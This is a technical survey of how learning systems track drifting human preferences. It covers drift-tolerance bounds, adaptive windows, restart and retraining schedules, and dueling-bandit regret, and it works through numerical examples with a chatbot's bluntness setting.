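A low average error gives weak protection, because a mean squared error of 0.0006 still allows a squared error a thousand times larger in one case out of a thousand. So Cutler and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds at any chosen round with probability at least 1 − δ. In this bound, the noise and drift terms are at most a constant times log(e/δ) times their size in the first bound. The factor log(e/δ) is about 3.3 for a failure rate of one in ten, 7.9 for one in a thousand, and 14.8 for one in a million.

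The guarantee applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.001 a system that runs for a million rounds could fail in a thousand of them. It also assumes that very large errors and movements are extremely rare. A political shock that moves opinion hundreds of times further than usual breaks that assumption, unless the developer sets Δ so high that the bound is no longer useful in normal times. Cutler and colleagues extend their results to targets that react to the system, but the system then follows an equilibrium that may differ from the best setting.

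### Following a rule instead of a number

Some preferences are easier to describe as a rule, such as which replies are acceptable, than as a point on a scale. *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (Helmbold and Long, 1991) began the study of how fast such a rule can change while a learner keeps up. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (1994), Helmbold and Long compare the learner to Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and wakes to a world he no longer knows, and ask how long he could nap at a time without losing track of how the world has changed.

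In this model, the learner receives a random case in each round, predicts yes or no, and then sees the correct label. The rule that determines the correct labels may change between rounds, but the old and new rules must agree on all but a share Δ of cases. The learner succeeds if its chance of a mistake eventually stays below ε.

The answer depends on how complicated the possible rules are. The usual measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Suppose each rule accepts all replies below some level of frankness. A single reply can get either label, but no such rule rejects the gentler of two replies while accepting the blunter one, so d = 1. Rules that accept a range between two cut-offs have d = 2. Weighted checklists of n features with a pass mark have d = n + 1, so d = 1,000 corresponds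 to 999 features.

Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, proved that a learner can keep its error below ε if the rule changes by no more than order ε²/d per example. This improved an earlier result of Helmbold and Long by a logarithmic factor.

A rough calculation explains the formula. Suppose the learner uses the last m examples. If the true rule had not changed, the remaining error would be about d/m, because a rule that is wrong on a share ε of cases is contradicted about once every 1/ε examples, and one contradiction rules it out. But the true rule may have changed on up to mΔ of cases since the oldest example. The two errors are equal when m = √(d/Δ), and each is then √(dΔ). Setting this equal to ε gives Δ = ε²/d.

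If labels are sometimes wrong, a single contradiction is no longer enough to reject a rule. The learner has to compare how often rules fail, and detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² examples. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the trade-off as √(d/m) + mΔ. This gives an excess error over the best available rule of order (dΔ)^(1/3), and a tolerable drift of ε³/d. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proves that a drift of this order is the most any learner can follow in general, and that a learner can nearly achieve it. The tolerable drift also scales with ε³ for the dial, because averaging m noisy answers likewise leaves an error proportional to 1/√m.

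For ε = 0.05 and d = 1,000, with constants and logarithms left out:

| Labels | Tolerable change per example | Examples in use | Fastest the rule may change on 1% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always correct | ε²/d = 0.0000025 | 20,000 | every 4,000 examples |
| sometimes wrong | ε³/d = 0.000000125 | 400,000 | every 80,000 examples |

Human judgments of which replies are acceptable belong in the second row, because the same person often answers differently when asked again. This noise makes the limit on how fast preferences can move twenty times stricter.

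Helmbold and Long also proved that for some kinds of rule, including weighted checklists, no learner can follow a drift faster than order ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) describes the kind of rule used in the proof, which has n separate cut-offs, each in its own part of the range of cases. With 1,000 cut-offs and a total permitted error of 5%, each cut-off may be wrong on only 0.005% of all cases. A random example falls in that 0.005% about once in 20,000 rounds, and by then the cut-off may have moved again.

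The constants leave a wide gap here too. The lower bound in Hanneke and colleagues rules out success only when the change is at least e⁴·ε²/n per example, or 0.00014 in this case. At that rate, the rule would change on 1% of cases every 73 examples, more than fifty times faster than in the first row of the table.

The method that reaches ε²/d may also take impractically long to run. Helmbold and Long's faster alternative tolerates drift of only about ε²/(d²·log(1/ε)), which is 3,000 times less in the example. Hanneke and colleagues nearly closed this gap for one simple class of rules, assuming that cases are spread evenly in all directions.

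None of these figures applies directly to a chatbot. A reward model has billions of adjustable numbers, and if d were a billion, the formula would allow a 1% change only once in four billion examples. Large neural networks usually learn from far less data than their VC dimension suggests, so the real limit is probably much looser. No one has a comparable formula for it.

### Past the limit

A system's error rises gradually once drift exceeds the tolerable rate. On the dial, an eightfold increase in drift doubles the error if the developer adjusts the step size. For rules with correct labels, error grows as √(dΔ). With d = 1,000, the error is 5% at the tolerable rate and 50%, no better than guessing, at a hundred times that rate.

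A system can reasonably be said to have lost its target when it would do better by ignoring its feedback. Suppose the public's preference moves steadily back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, and answers have a typical error of 0.3. If each move from one end to the other takes fewer than about 90 answers, no constant step size gives a lower error than leaving the dial at 0.5. *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods* describes a similar case for losses that may be nearly flat. If the target can move about as far in one round as the region it occupies is wide, the guarantee for a tracking method is weaker than the guarantee for staying put.

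### Jumps

A sudden jump in preferences produces more total squared error than steady drift over the same distance, but the error shrinks sooner. Suppose a system with a step size of 0.1 tracks a target that moves from 0.3 to 0.7, with no noise. If the target moves evenly over 100 rounds, the lag settles near 0.04 and the squared errors add up to about 0.14. If it jumps, they add up to 0.84, six times as much. The first users after the jump get an assistant that is wrong by 0.4. After 22 rounds the error is below 0.04, whereas under steady drift it stays near 0.04 until the target stops moving.

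Khodadadian's measure of movement reflects this difference by adding up squared distances. The jump and the gradual move both have a path length of 0.4, but the jump contributes 0.16 and the gradual move only 0.0016.

For rules, occasional jumps can be easier to handle than steady drift of the same average size. Suppose the rule changes completely every 200,000 examples and stays fixed in between. The average change is 0.000005 per example, twice the tolerable steady rate in the first row of the table. A learner that knows when the change happened can discard all older examples and relearn the rule in about 20,000 new ones, so it meets the 5% target about 90% of the time. The general bound that Hanneke and colleagues discuss also allows for occasional complete changes. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) studied a seller setting prices while demand changes. They also found that smooth and bursty change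 differ sharply, both in the best achievable revenue and in the kind of pricing policy that achieves it.

### Wandering and trends

The limit of 0.77·ε³/σ² applies when the target keeps moving in the same direction, so that each round adds to the lag. If the target moves up or down at random, many of the moves cancel. With a typical move of w per round, the mean squared error for a small step size η is about ησ²/2 + w²/(2η). The best step size is w/σ, which gives a mean squared error of σ·w. For a typical answer error of σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the assistant can tolerate random moves of 0.004 per answer, more than six times the limit for steady drift.

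As with regret, a steady trend is easier to follow if the developer can forecast it. If the developer adds the forecast movement to the setting each round, the lag disappears, and very small steps can then average out the noise. *Learning under persistent drift* (Freund and Mansour, 1997) studies the equivalent problem for rules. In its model, the environment changes from one extreme to another at a constant rate, which may be fast, and a simple scheme for weighting past examples makes use of the constant direction.

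Usually the developer has to estimate the trend from the same noisy answers. She could fit a straight line to the last 400 answers and use its endpoint as the setting. With a typical answer error of 0.1, the endpoint's random error would be about 0.01. Estimating a slope as well as a level makes the noise variance four times that of a plain average, but the line still does much better than the best constant step size, which gives a total error of 0.024 when the drift rate is 0.001.

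The risk is that the trend ends. If public preferences reverse at the same speed, the line keeps pointing the old way until enough new answers arrive, and it overshoots the target by 0.12 about 130 answers after the turn. The assistant that only moved toward each new answer would never lag by more than 0.014.

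## How much of the past should a learner forget when nobody knows the drift rate?

The best step size, window, discount and restart interval all depend on the drift rate, which the developer doesn't know and can't easily measure. The assistant gets one answer per round with a typical error of 0.1, while the target may move by only 0.001. Mazzetto and Upfal say that explicitly estimating drift from such data is often impossible.

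Suppose the true drift rate v is 0.001 per answer and the developer's guess is wrong by a factor of ten. She can use a constant step size or average the last m answers. The average lags the current preference by about v·m/2 and has a noise variance of σ²/m, where σ² is the noise variance of a single answer, so the window that minimizes mean squared error is m = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3).

| Guessed drift rate | Step size | Root-mean-square error | Window | Root-mean-square error |
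| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 (too low) | 0.016 | 0.064 | 126 answers | 0.064 |
| 0.001 (correct) | 0.074 | 0.024 | 27 answers | 0.024 |
| 0.01 (too high) | 0.34 | 0.046 | 6 answers | 0.041 |

Guessing the drift rate too low multiplies the mean squared error by about seven, while guessing too high multiplies it by three or four. Guessing too low does more harm because the squared lag grows with the square of the window's length, while the noise variance falls only in inverse proportion to its length. A developer who is unsure should therefore forget too much rather than too little. The step-size figures also apply to a discount, since a step size of 0.074 cuts the weight of every old answer by 7.4% each round. The restart interval (T/V_T)^(2/3) is just as sensitive, since a tenfold error in V_T changes it by a factor of 4.6.

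### Many learners at once

One remedy is to run learners with different step sizes and give more weight to those that do well. This is how Zhang, Lu and Zhou reached the best rate without knowing the path length. Their algorithm, Ader, runs N copies of online gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before:

η_i = 2^(i−1)·(D/G)·√(7/(2T)), with N = ⌈½·log₂(1 + 4T/7)⌉ + 1

Here D is the width of the range, G is the steepest slope, and the brackets mean rounding up. Ader needs 8 copies for 10,000 rounds, 11 for a million and 16 for a billion. On the dial, with T = 10,000, the third copy moves 7.5% of the way toward each answer, almost exactly the right step size for a drift rate of 0.001.

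The assistant uses the weighted average of the copies' settings. After each round, Ader multiplies every copy's weight by e^(−α·loss) and rescales the weights to add up to one. For a path length of 10 over 10,000 rounds, its regret bound on the dial is about 1,570, compared with about 970 for a single copy whose step size is tuned to the known path length. Most of the difference comes from the coarse grid of step sizes, and finding the right copy adds only about 110.

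In practice the weights may change very slowly. The guarantee covers every convex loss, so α has to be small. When losses lie between 0 and 1, α is √(8/T), or 0.028 for T = 10,000 rounds. The copy with the smallest steps starts with 56% of the weight. At a drift rate of 0.001, its mean squared error is five times that of the third copy, but it would still have about 45% of the weight after those 10,000 rounds.

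Ader also needs feedback that applies to every copy. A numerical answer is enough, because the developer can calculate how far each copy's setting was from it. Another version replaces the loss with a straight line that touches it at the setting in use, so a single slope reading works for all copies. But a thumbs-up for one reply gives no information about the reply another copy would have produced. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, note that methods of this kind can work very well with full feedback but are suboptimal when the learner sees only the result of its own choice.

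### Doing well in every interval

The copies can have different starting rounds instead of different step sizes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods*, start a new copy every round and retire old ones on a schedule based on the digits of the round number. In the decimal version, the 18 copies running in round 486 started in rounds 100, 200, 300 and 400, in every tenth round from 410 to 480, and in rounds 481 to 486. A few copies in succession can cover any stretch of time. For example, the copies that started in rounds 111, 120 and 200 cover rounds 111 to 832.

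The aim is low adaptive regret, which is the largest static regret in any interval of τ rounds. For the dial:

adaptive regret(τ) = max over intervals I of length τ of [Σ (x_t − θ_t)² − min over x of Σ (x − θ_t)²]

where both sums run over the rounds in I. An older definition takes the maximum over intervals of every length at once. A bound of √(T·log T) on that quantity is about 300 for 10,000 rounds, so it gives no protection in an interval of 100 rounds, where the loss cannot exceed 100 anyway.

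Low adaptive regret leads to low dynamic regret. Cut the run into intervals, and let V_I be the variation inside interval I. The learner does nearly as well as the best fixed setting in each interval. By the earlier argument about blocks, that setting loses at most 2|I|·V_I more than a comparator that follows the target, where |I| is the number of rounds. Therefore

dynamic regret ≤ min over all ways of cutting the run of Σ [adaptive regret(|I|) + 2|I|·V_I]

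Here the learner does not have to choose a block length. The bound holds for every way of dividing the run into blocks, so the best one can be chosen afterwards in the analysis. If the target jumps a few times and otherwise stays still, dividing the run at the jumps makes every V_I zero. For convex losses in general, the resulting rate is V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3), which for T = 10,000 is about twice the best rate with known variation. Low dynamic regret does not guarantee low adaptive regret, because a small total can still include a long stretch of poor performance.

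Squared loss also allows faster reweighting. If answers stay between 0 and 1, the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues can use α = 1/2, so copies that perform poorly lose weight about 18 times as fast as in Ader.

### Lengthening the window until the data disagree

Keeping eighteen copies of a dial takes almost no compute, but doing the same with a language model would take a lot. A less demanding approach is to train one model and use the data to set how far back its window reaches.

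The algorithm of Mazzetto and Upfal starts with the latest sample and tries to double the window. At each step it compares the last r samples with the last 2r. If they differ by no more than 4·S(r), where S(r) is a bound on the noise in r samples, it doubles the window and tries again. Otherwise it stops and uses the last r samples. With high probability,

error ≤ constant · min over r of [noise in r samples + largest change within the last r rounds]

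apart from a term that grows extremely slowly with r. A learner that knew the drift would minimize the same sum, so not knowing it costs only a constant factor. The constant may be large, because the proof multiplies the noise term by 21.

Slow drift on the dial can go undetected for too long. If S(r) is σ/√r and the drift rate v is 0.001, drift separates the two averages by r·v/2. At 64 answers the separation is 0.032, below the tolerance of 0.05, so the window usually doubles. At 128 answers the separation is 0.064, above the tolerance of 0.035, so the window stops growing. The resulting error is 0.065, about the same as from guessing the drift rate ten times too low.

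A stricter test reduces the lag but causes false alarms. If the tolerance is only twice the typical random difference between the averages, the window usually stops at 32 or 64 answers. But more than one time in five it stops at 16 or fewer, mostly because of noise.

To learn a rule, such as which replies are acceptable, Hanneke and colleagues use the longest recent window that a single rule fits with few mistakes. Ignoring constants, they allow about d·log(m/d) mistakes in m examples, where d is the VC dimension. Their error bound is again a minimum over windows, now of the average change in the rule plus about d·log(m/d)/m. Under steady drift of Δ per example, this gives an error of about √(dΔ·log(1/Δ)), slightly more than the √(dΔ) possible when the drift rate is known. The method assumes that all labels are correct. The number of wrong labels would grow in proportion to the window, but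 the number of allowed mistakes grows only logarithmically, so wrong labels would eventually stop the window from growing even if the rule never changed.

Users may also choose among several options instead of giving a number. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) presents a way to estimate the current share of each option. If there are k options and the shares change by at most a known Δ per round, the best window is about (k/Δ²)^(1/3) answers and the error is about (kΔ)^(1/3). The earlier adaptive method needs to know k in advance and assumes the worst case for noise. Mazzetto's algorithm estimates the noise from the observed shares, which helps when most options are rare. If an assistant has 1,000 possible tones but users want only ten of them, the error falls from about 0.22 to 0.05 with Δ = 0.00001 and constants set to one.

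Seasonal change is a problem for all these windows. Suppose students want blunter comments every May, before their exams. The most useful data come from the previous May, but a window that reaches back that far also includes the eleven months in between. An adaptive window therefore shrinks every May, and the learner has to relearn the same preference. Small oscillations do less harm. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a rule that changes a little in every round but never gets far from its current form. Their window can keep growing then, because the bound depends on the largest distance from the present, not the sum of all the changes.

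### Restarting after an alarm

A developer often learns only how users rate the tone the assistant used. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines that reveal a payout only for the lever the player pulls. An assistant that has settled on blunt replies may keep getting decent ratings long after users have come to prefer gentle ones. It has to try gentle replies again to discover the change.

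Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, adapts an algorithm for a fixed environment to a changing one. The algorithm must supply an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER works in blocks, each twice as long as the last, and randomly schedules fresh copies of the algorithm inside each block. For a typical algorithm, a block of 1,024 rounds has one copy lasting the whole block, about four lasting 64 rounds and about 32 lasting a single round. In each round, the assistant follows the shortest copy scheduled for that round and pauses the others.

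MASTER runs two tests for change. One raises an alarm when a copy earns clearly more than the optimistic estimate of what was possible, which suggests that some neglected option has improved. The other raises an alarm when rewards fall well below the estimates. After either alarm, MASTER discards what it has learned and starts again.

Wei and Luo published a regret guarantee for unknown drift that matches the best rates for known drift, up to logarithmic factors. With T = 10,000 rounds divided into ten stable periods, the rate is √(10·T) ≈ 316. They note that a fixed window, discount or restart interval gives at best about 1,000 in this case, even if the developer knows the number of changes.

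Later work undermines this result. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proved that MASTER's tests cannot raise an alarm in runs shorter than 1.24 billion rounds. MASTER's regret bound also exceeds the largest possible regret until a run reaches about 4×10^14 rounds. In *DARLING* (2026), Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli found an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee. The proof treats the random scheduling of copies as independent of when a block ends, but a copy can trigger the alarm that ends the block. They know of no way to repair the proof, though the guarantee might still be true. Wei and Luo credit earlier, more specialized algorithms with similar guarantees for simpler bandit problems.

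*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct method, DAL. It combines an ordinary learner, a statistical test for a shift in average rewards, and occasional forced trials of options the learner might otherwise neglect. When the test signals a shift, DAL resets the learner. If changes are large enough and far enough apart, and the forced trials do not add too much regret, DAL's regret grows at about the same rate as it would for a learner given the exact restart times.

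The dial shows why both conditions matter. If a long record has established the old level, detecting a jump of size J takes roughly 2σ²·log(1/δ)/J² answers, where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. For δ = 0.001, a jump of 0.05 takes about 55 answers and a jump of 0.01 about 1,400. Reducing δ to one in a million doubles both numbers. If the system tries the option whose rating has changed in only 1% of its replies, detection takes a hundred times as many rounds.

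DAL did well in simulations of 50,000 rounds across nine kinds of bandit problem, including some with gradual drift. A separate test on three of them, in which the target moved at random, compared DAL with a discounting method that was given the true amount of variation. At the smallest drift rates tested, the discounting method had 3.4 times DAL's regret in one setting and 7.3 times in another. Once drift was large enough, it had lower regret than DAL in two of the three settings. The test is encouraging for slow drift, but there is no proof for that case.

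The forced trials probably contributed little to these results. With ten options to test, under the paper's formula, the second set of trials would come about 165,000 rounds after the first, unless an alarm came sooner. In many of the experiments, the detector also used the learner's ordinary observations, and the proof does not cover that use.

### When to retrain

A company also has to pay for data, computing and testing each time it retrains a model. Suppose it retrains after every H answers, each retraining costs c in units of squared error, and a newly trained model starts on target. The gap then grows by v per answer, and the average loss is

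v²H²/3 + c/H

which is smallest when H = (3c/(2v²))^(1/3). At that interval, the company spends twice as much on retraining as it loses to drift.

For example, suppose the assistant gets a million answers a year while the target moves by 0.1, so v is 0.0000001. Suppose also that one retraining counts as much loss as 10,000 replies that each miss by 0.1, so c is 100. The best interval is then about 247,000 answers, or three months. Noise hardly matters at this volume, since the latest 10,000 answers are enough to estimate the target to within about 0.001. If the retraining used every answer since the previous one, the new model would start half an interval behind the target, which would more than triple the loss from drift.

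The best interval again depends on the unknown drift rate. The company could instead measure the gap regularly and retrain when it reaches a threshold. The best threshold is v·H = (3cv/2)^(1/3), which changes much less with v than the best interval does:

| Guessed movement per year | Retrain every | Yearly loss | Retrain at a gap of | Yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (too low) | 14 months | 4,455 | 0.011 | 917 |
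| 0.1 (correct) | 3 months | 608 | 0.025 | 608 |
| 1 (too high) | 19 days | 1,891 | 0.053 | 1,129 |

A tenfold error in the guess at the drift rate multiplies the yearly loss by three to seven with a fixed schedule, but less than doubles it with a threshold, not counting the resources the measurements use. The measurements must be unbiased, but they can be small, because 1,000 answers are enough to measure the gap to within about 0.003.

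## What changes when people only say which of two answers they prefer?

So far, the assistant has received a number or a rating after each answer, but most preference data for chatbots consist of comparisons. A choice between two answers shows which way to adjust the assistant but gives little information about how far, and no direct information about answers the user never saw.

### One choice at a time

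Suppose a user's Bradley-Terry score for an assistant's bluntness setting is minus ten times its squared distance from the user's target. The target is 0.5, the assistant is at 0.4, and it shows two replies, at 0.3 and 0.5. The user picks the blunter reply 60% of the time, so it takes about 25 choices for that lead to match its typical random error. One numerical answer from the user about the target, with a typical error of 0.1, gives as much evidence. If the replies were at 0.39 and 0.41, the user would pick the blunter one only 51% of the time, and the same evidence would take about 2,500 choices. But replies that are further apart serve the user worse on average. Their mean squared distance from the target is 0.02 for the wide pair and 0.0101 for the narrow one.

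Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, turn such choices into rough slope readings. Their method shows two settings at a distance h on either side of the current one and treats the winner as the downhill direction. The estimated slope has a size proportional to 1/h, so a small h makes it very noisy, while a large h adds a loss of about h per round. With constants set to one, regret against a fixed comparator is at most

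√T/h + h·T

The best choice is h = T^(−1/4), which gives a regret of T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds that is 1,000, compared with 100 for direct slope readings. If the comparator's path length P_T is unknown and the dial has width 1, the bound is T^(3/4)·√(1 + P_T). For a path length of 10 over the same 10,000 rounds, that is about 3,300, ten times the bound for slope readings.

These are upper bounds, so relying on comparisons may hurt performance less than they suggest. For smooth, strongly convex losses, such as the squared loss, Lu and colleagues again get a bound close to √T, though only against a fixed comparator. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that when scores never change and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from ratings, apart from logarithmic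 factors and a term that matters less as the run gets longer. Their algorithm chooses both answers together, favoring pairs in which both look good and the difference between them is still uncertain.

The extra term can be very large when some answers are much better than others. If two scores are 10 apart, people choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) deals with the same problem, in which a large difference in scores pushes the choice probability close to 0 or 1. When preferences drift, this can hide early changes. If the gap between two scores shrinks from 6 to 5, the rate at which people choose the lower-scoring answer rises only from about one in 400 to one in 150. If the gap shrinks from 1 to 0, that rate rises from 27% to 50%.

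### Choosing among separate answers

A person's choice between two settings on a dial also gives information about nearby settings. But the options are often separate, such as ten ways to decline a request. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows two of K possible answers in each round and learns only which one the person prefers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and the preference within any pair may change while the learner is showing others.

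The usual comparator is the Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer more than half the time. Write P_t(a, b) for the chance that answer a beats answer b in round t, and call P_t(a, b) − ½ the margin of a over b. If the learner shows answers i_t and j_t while the current winner is a*_t, then

dynamic regret = Σ ½·[(P_t(a*_t, i_t) − ½) + (P_t(a*_t, j_t) − ½)]

The loss in a round is at most ½. It is zero when the learner shows the winner in both places, which is how the model represents a learner that has stopped experimenting.

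*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gives the basic regret rates for changing preferences. Its algorithm runs two players. Each picks one of the two answers to show and gives more weight to answers that win. After every round, each player also gives all its answers a tiny share of the total weight, so an answer that has lost for a long time can recover quickly when tastes change. If preferences change L times and the learner knows L, regret is of order √(KLT), up to logarithmic factors. For gradual change, the paper applies a variation budget V_T to the win probabilities, and regret is of order (K·V_T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). It also proves that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

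For ten answers, 10,000 rounds and an amount of change equal to 10 in each measure, with constants and logarithms left out:

| What counts as change | Must the learner know the amount? | Rate | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any change in the preferences, L | yes | √(KLT) | 1,000 |
| any change in the preferences, L | no | L·√(KT) | 3,162 |
| a new winner, S times | no | K·√(ST) | 3,162 |
| total variation V_T | yes | (K·V_T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 2,154 |

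Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, prove the rate in the third row, which counts only changes of winner. There can be far fewer of these than changes in preferences. In one of their examples, one answer has a 55% chance of beating each of the other two in every round, while those two take turns beating each other with certainty. The preferences change in every round, so L equals T, but the winner never changes.

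The last row has the same form as the rate for ratings, so for a short list of answers and a known amount of change, comparisons have no worse a growth rate than ratings. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, describe the worst case for ratings, in which the best answer changes every K^(1/3)·(T/V_T)^(2/3) rounds and the others are all equally good. In the example, the best answer changes every 215 rounds and is better than the rest by about 0.22, and the learner can try each of the ten answers only about 21 times before the next change.

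### When answers share features

A chatbot rarely chooses from a short fixed list of answers, so a common simplification describes each answer by d features, such as length, warmth and frankness, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. Drift is the total distance B that the weights move over T rounds. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, prove that every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order d^(2/3)·B^(1/3)·T^(2/3), even when users rate each answer directly. Comparisons should not make the problem easier, since anyone who has two ratings can work out which answer won.

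The proof again uses blocks of H rounds. At the start of each block, nature sets each weight to either +√(d/(4H)) or −√(d/(4H)). These weights are too small for the learner to determine their signs reliably before the block ends, so it loses about d·√H per block, or d·T/√H in total. The list of weights can move by up to d/√H between blocks, so the run uses at most d·T/H^(3/2) of the budget. Setting this equal to B gives H = (dT/B)^(2/3), and substituting H into the total loss gives the bound. With T = 10,000, B = 10 and constants set to one, regret is 1,000 for one feature and about 4,600 for ten.

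Cheung and colleagues match this rate, up to logarithms, by learning from a sliding window of recent rounds whose length depends on B. If B is unknown, they divide the run into blocks and let a second bandit algorithm choose the window for each block, which raises the rate to d^(2/3)·(B + 1)^(1/4)·T^(3/4). But Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* that the sliding-window guarantee depends on a geometric condition on the available answers. Without that condition, comparable methods guaranteed only B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) when the available answers differed from round to round, as they do when every user asks a different question.

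Hu and colleagues recover the better rate of B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) when B is known. They treat the weights as fixed within a block and drift as a small error in that assumption, then use a learner that tolerates such errors and competes with the best answer available in each round. In the example, the part of the rate that depends on time and drift falls from about 1,800 to 1,000. The dependence on features is d^(5/6), still slightly worse than the lower bound.

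### When every comparison looks like a fair coin

Counting changes of winner can still exaggerate the difficulty, because a new winner may be hardly better than the old one. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) study a stricter count. In each round, the current winner's margin over an answer is its win rate against that answer minus 50%. An answer has significant regret over a stretch of n rounds if these margins add up to at least √(K·n), where K is the number of answers. With three answers and 300 rounds, the threshold is 30, which an answer reaches by losing to the current winner 60% of the time. A significant shift occurs once every answer has had significant regret over some stretch since the last shift. Until then, the system can keep showing at least one answer without significant regret.

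Ideally, a learner's regret would be of order √(K·L̃·T), where L̃ is the number of significant shifts, without the learner knowing L̃. Some algorithms achieve this for ordinary bandits, where users rate single answers. Suk and Agarwal prove that no algorithm can achieve it in general when users only compare answers, even if every round has a Condorcet winner.

Their proof uses three answers and two preference tables. Each entry is the chance that the answer on the left beats the one at the top, and ε is a very small number, less than 1/√T. In the first table, A is the winner:

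| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ½ | ½ + ε | 1 |
| B | ½ − ε | ½ | ½ + ε |
| C | 0 | ½ − ε | ½ |

In the second, C is the winner:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ½ | ½ − ε | 0 |
| B | ½ + ε | ½ | ½ − ε |
| C | 1 | ½ + ε | ½ |

In each round, a coin toss decides which table applies. B never loses to the current winner by more than ε, so it stays safe for the whole run and no significant shift occurs. A and C are each the best answer in about half the rounds and disastrous in the rest.

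The learner cannot discover this, because averaged over the coin tosses, each answer wins any comparison with probability ½. A always beats C in half the rounds and always loses to it in the other half. A beats B with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, which also averages to ½, and the same holds for B against C.

A learner that happened to show B all the time would do very well here, but it would fail in a second world where B and C exchange roles, so that C is safe and B alternates between best and worst. Each comparison is a fair coin flip in that world too, so any algorithm behaves the same way in both.

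Over T rounds the algorithm fills 2T places. In the first world, each place it gives to A or C adds ⅛ to its regret on average, because that choice loses a margin of ½ in half the rounds and regret averages over the two places. If A and C fill at least T places, the algorithm loses at least T/8. Otherwise B fills more than T places, and the algorithm loses more than T/8 in the second world. These are averages over the coin tosses, so at least one sequence of tables causes a loss that large. For 10,000 rounds, T/8 is 1,250, while the hoped-for rate without significant shifts is √(KT), or about 173.

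Ratings would solve the problem. An answer that is nearly the best in every round has a higher average rating than one that is the worst half the time. Comparisons don't record how much better the preferred answer is, so a narrow win and a large one count the same.

The result is consistent with the earlier guarantees. The table and the winner change in about half of all rounds, so bounds based on L, S or V_T already allow regret proportional to time.

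### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

In the first table, A barely beats B and B barely beats C, but A always beats C. No set of Bradley-Terry scores could produce this, since two tiny leads cannot add up to a certain win. Suk and Agarwal show that the guarantee returns if the preferences in every round meet two conditions. There must be an order of the answers such that, whenever A ranks above B and B above C:

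- strong stochastic transitivity: the margin of A over C is at least as large as the margin of A over B and the margin of B over C
- the stochastic triangle inequality: the margin of A over C is no larger than the other two margins combined

The tables above meet the first condition and break the second. Suk and Agarwal also give a pair that does the reverse. One answer always loses to the other two by ε, while those two randomly take turns beating each other by a wide margin. The first answer is safe because it never loses by more than ε, but to the learner it looks at most very slightly worse than the others.

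Under both conditions, their algorithm METASWIFT has a regret at most of order √(K·(L̃ + 1)·T) times (log T)³. In each round it compares its current candidate with a random rival. It drops rivals that have lost too much, and replaces the candidate when another answer has done clearly better than the recent candidates. At random times it brings dropped answers back for another trial. The two conditions let it draw conclusions about answers it has never compared directly. For 10,000 rounds the logarithmic factor is about 780, so the bound exceeds the greatest possible regret.

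The simulations are more informative about ordinary run lengths. They used ten answers and 50,000 rounds, with choices that followed the Bradley-Terry model:

| Algorithm | Regret with no changes | Regret with four changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interleaved Filtering, which assumes fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

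When preferences did not change, METASWIFT, which is designed to handle change, had more than twenty times the regret of the algorithm that assumed fixed preferences. With four changes, it had less regret than that algorithm.

### Do human preferences meet the conditions?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes both conditions, so its fitted scores satisfy them whether or not users' preferences do. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, call the conditions "arguably unrealistic" and point out that preferences can form a cycle, as tournament results sometimes do.

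Ordinary disagreement between users is enough to break these conditions. Suppose A is a gentle answer, C is the same answer with a spelling mistake, and B is blunt. Half the users rank them A, C, B and the other half rank them B, A, C. Everyone prefers A to C, but B ties with both. No ordering meets both conditions, even though each user's ranking is consistent. Pooling users' preferences can also produce a cycle. If a third of users rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. There is then no Condorcet winner, so the regret formula has nothing to compare the system with.

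A single person's preferences could also violate the triangle inequality. Someone who can't distinguish a frankness of 0.4 from 0.5, or 0.5 from 0.6, may still reliably prefer 0.4 to 0.6. How often real users depart from the conditions by enough to matter is an empirical question, but these examples are ordinary enough that a developer shouldn't assume that pooled data meets the conditions.

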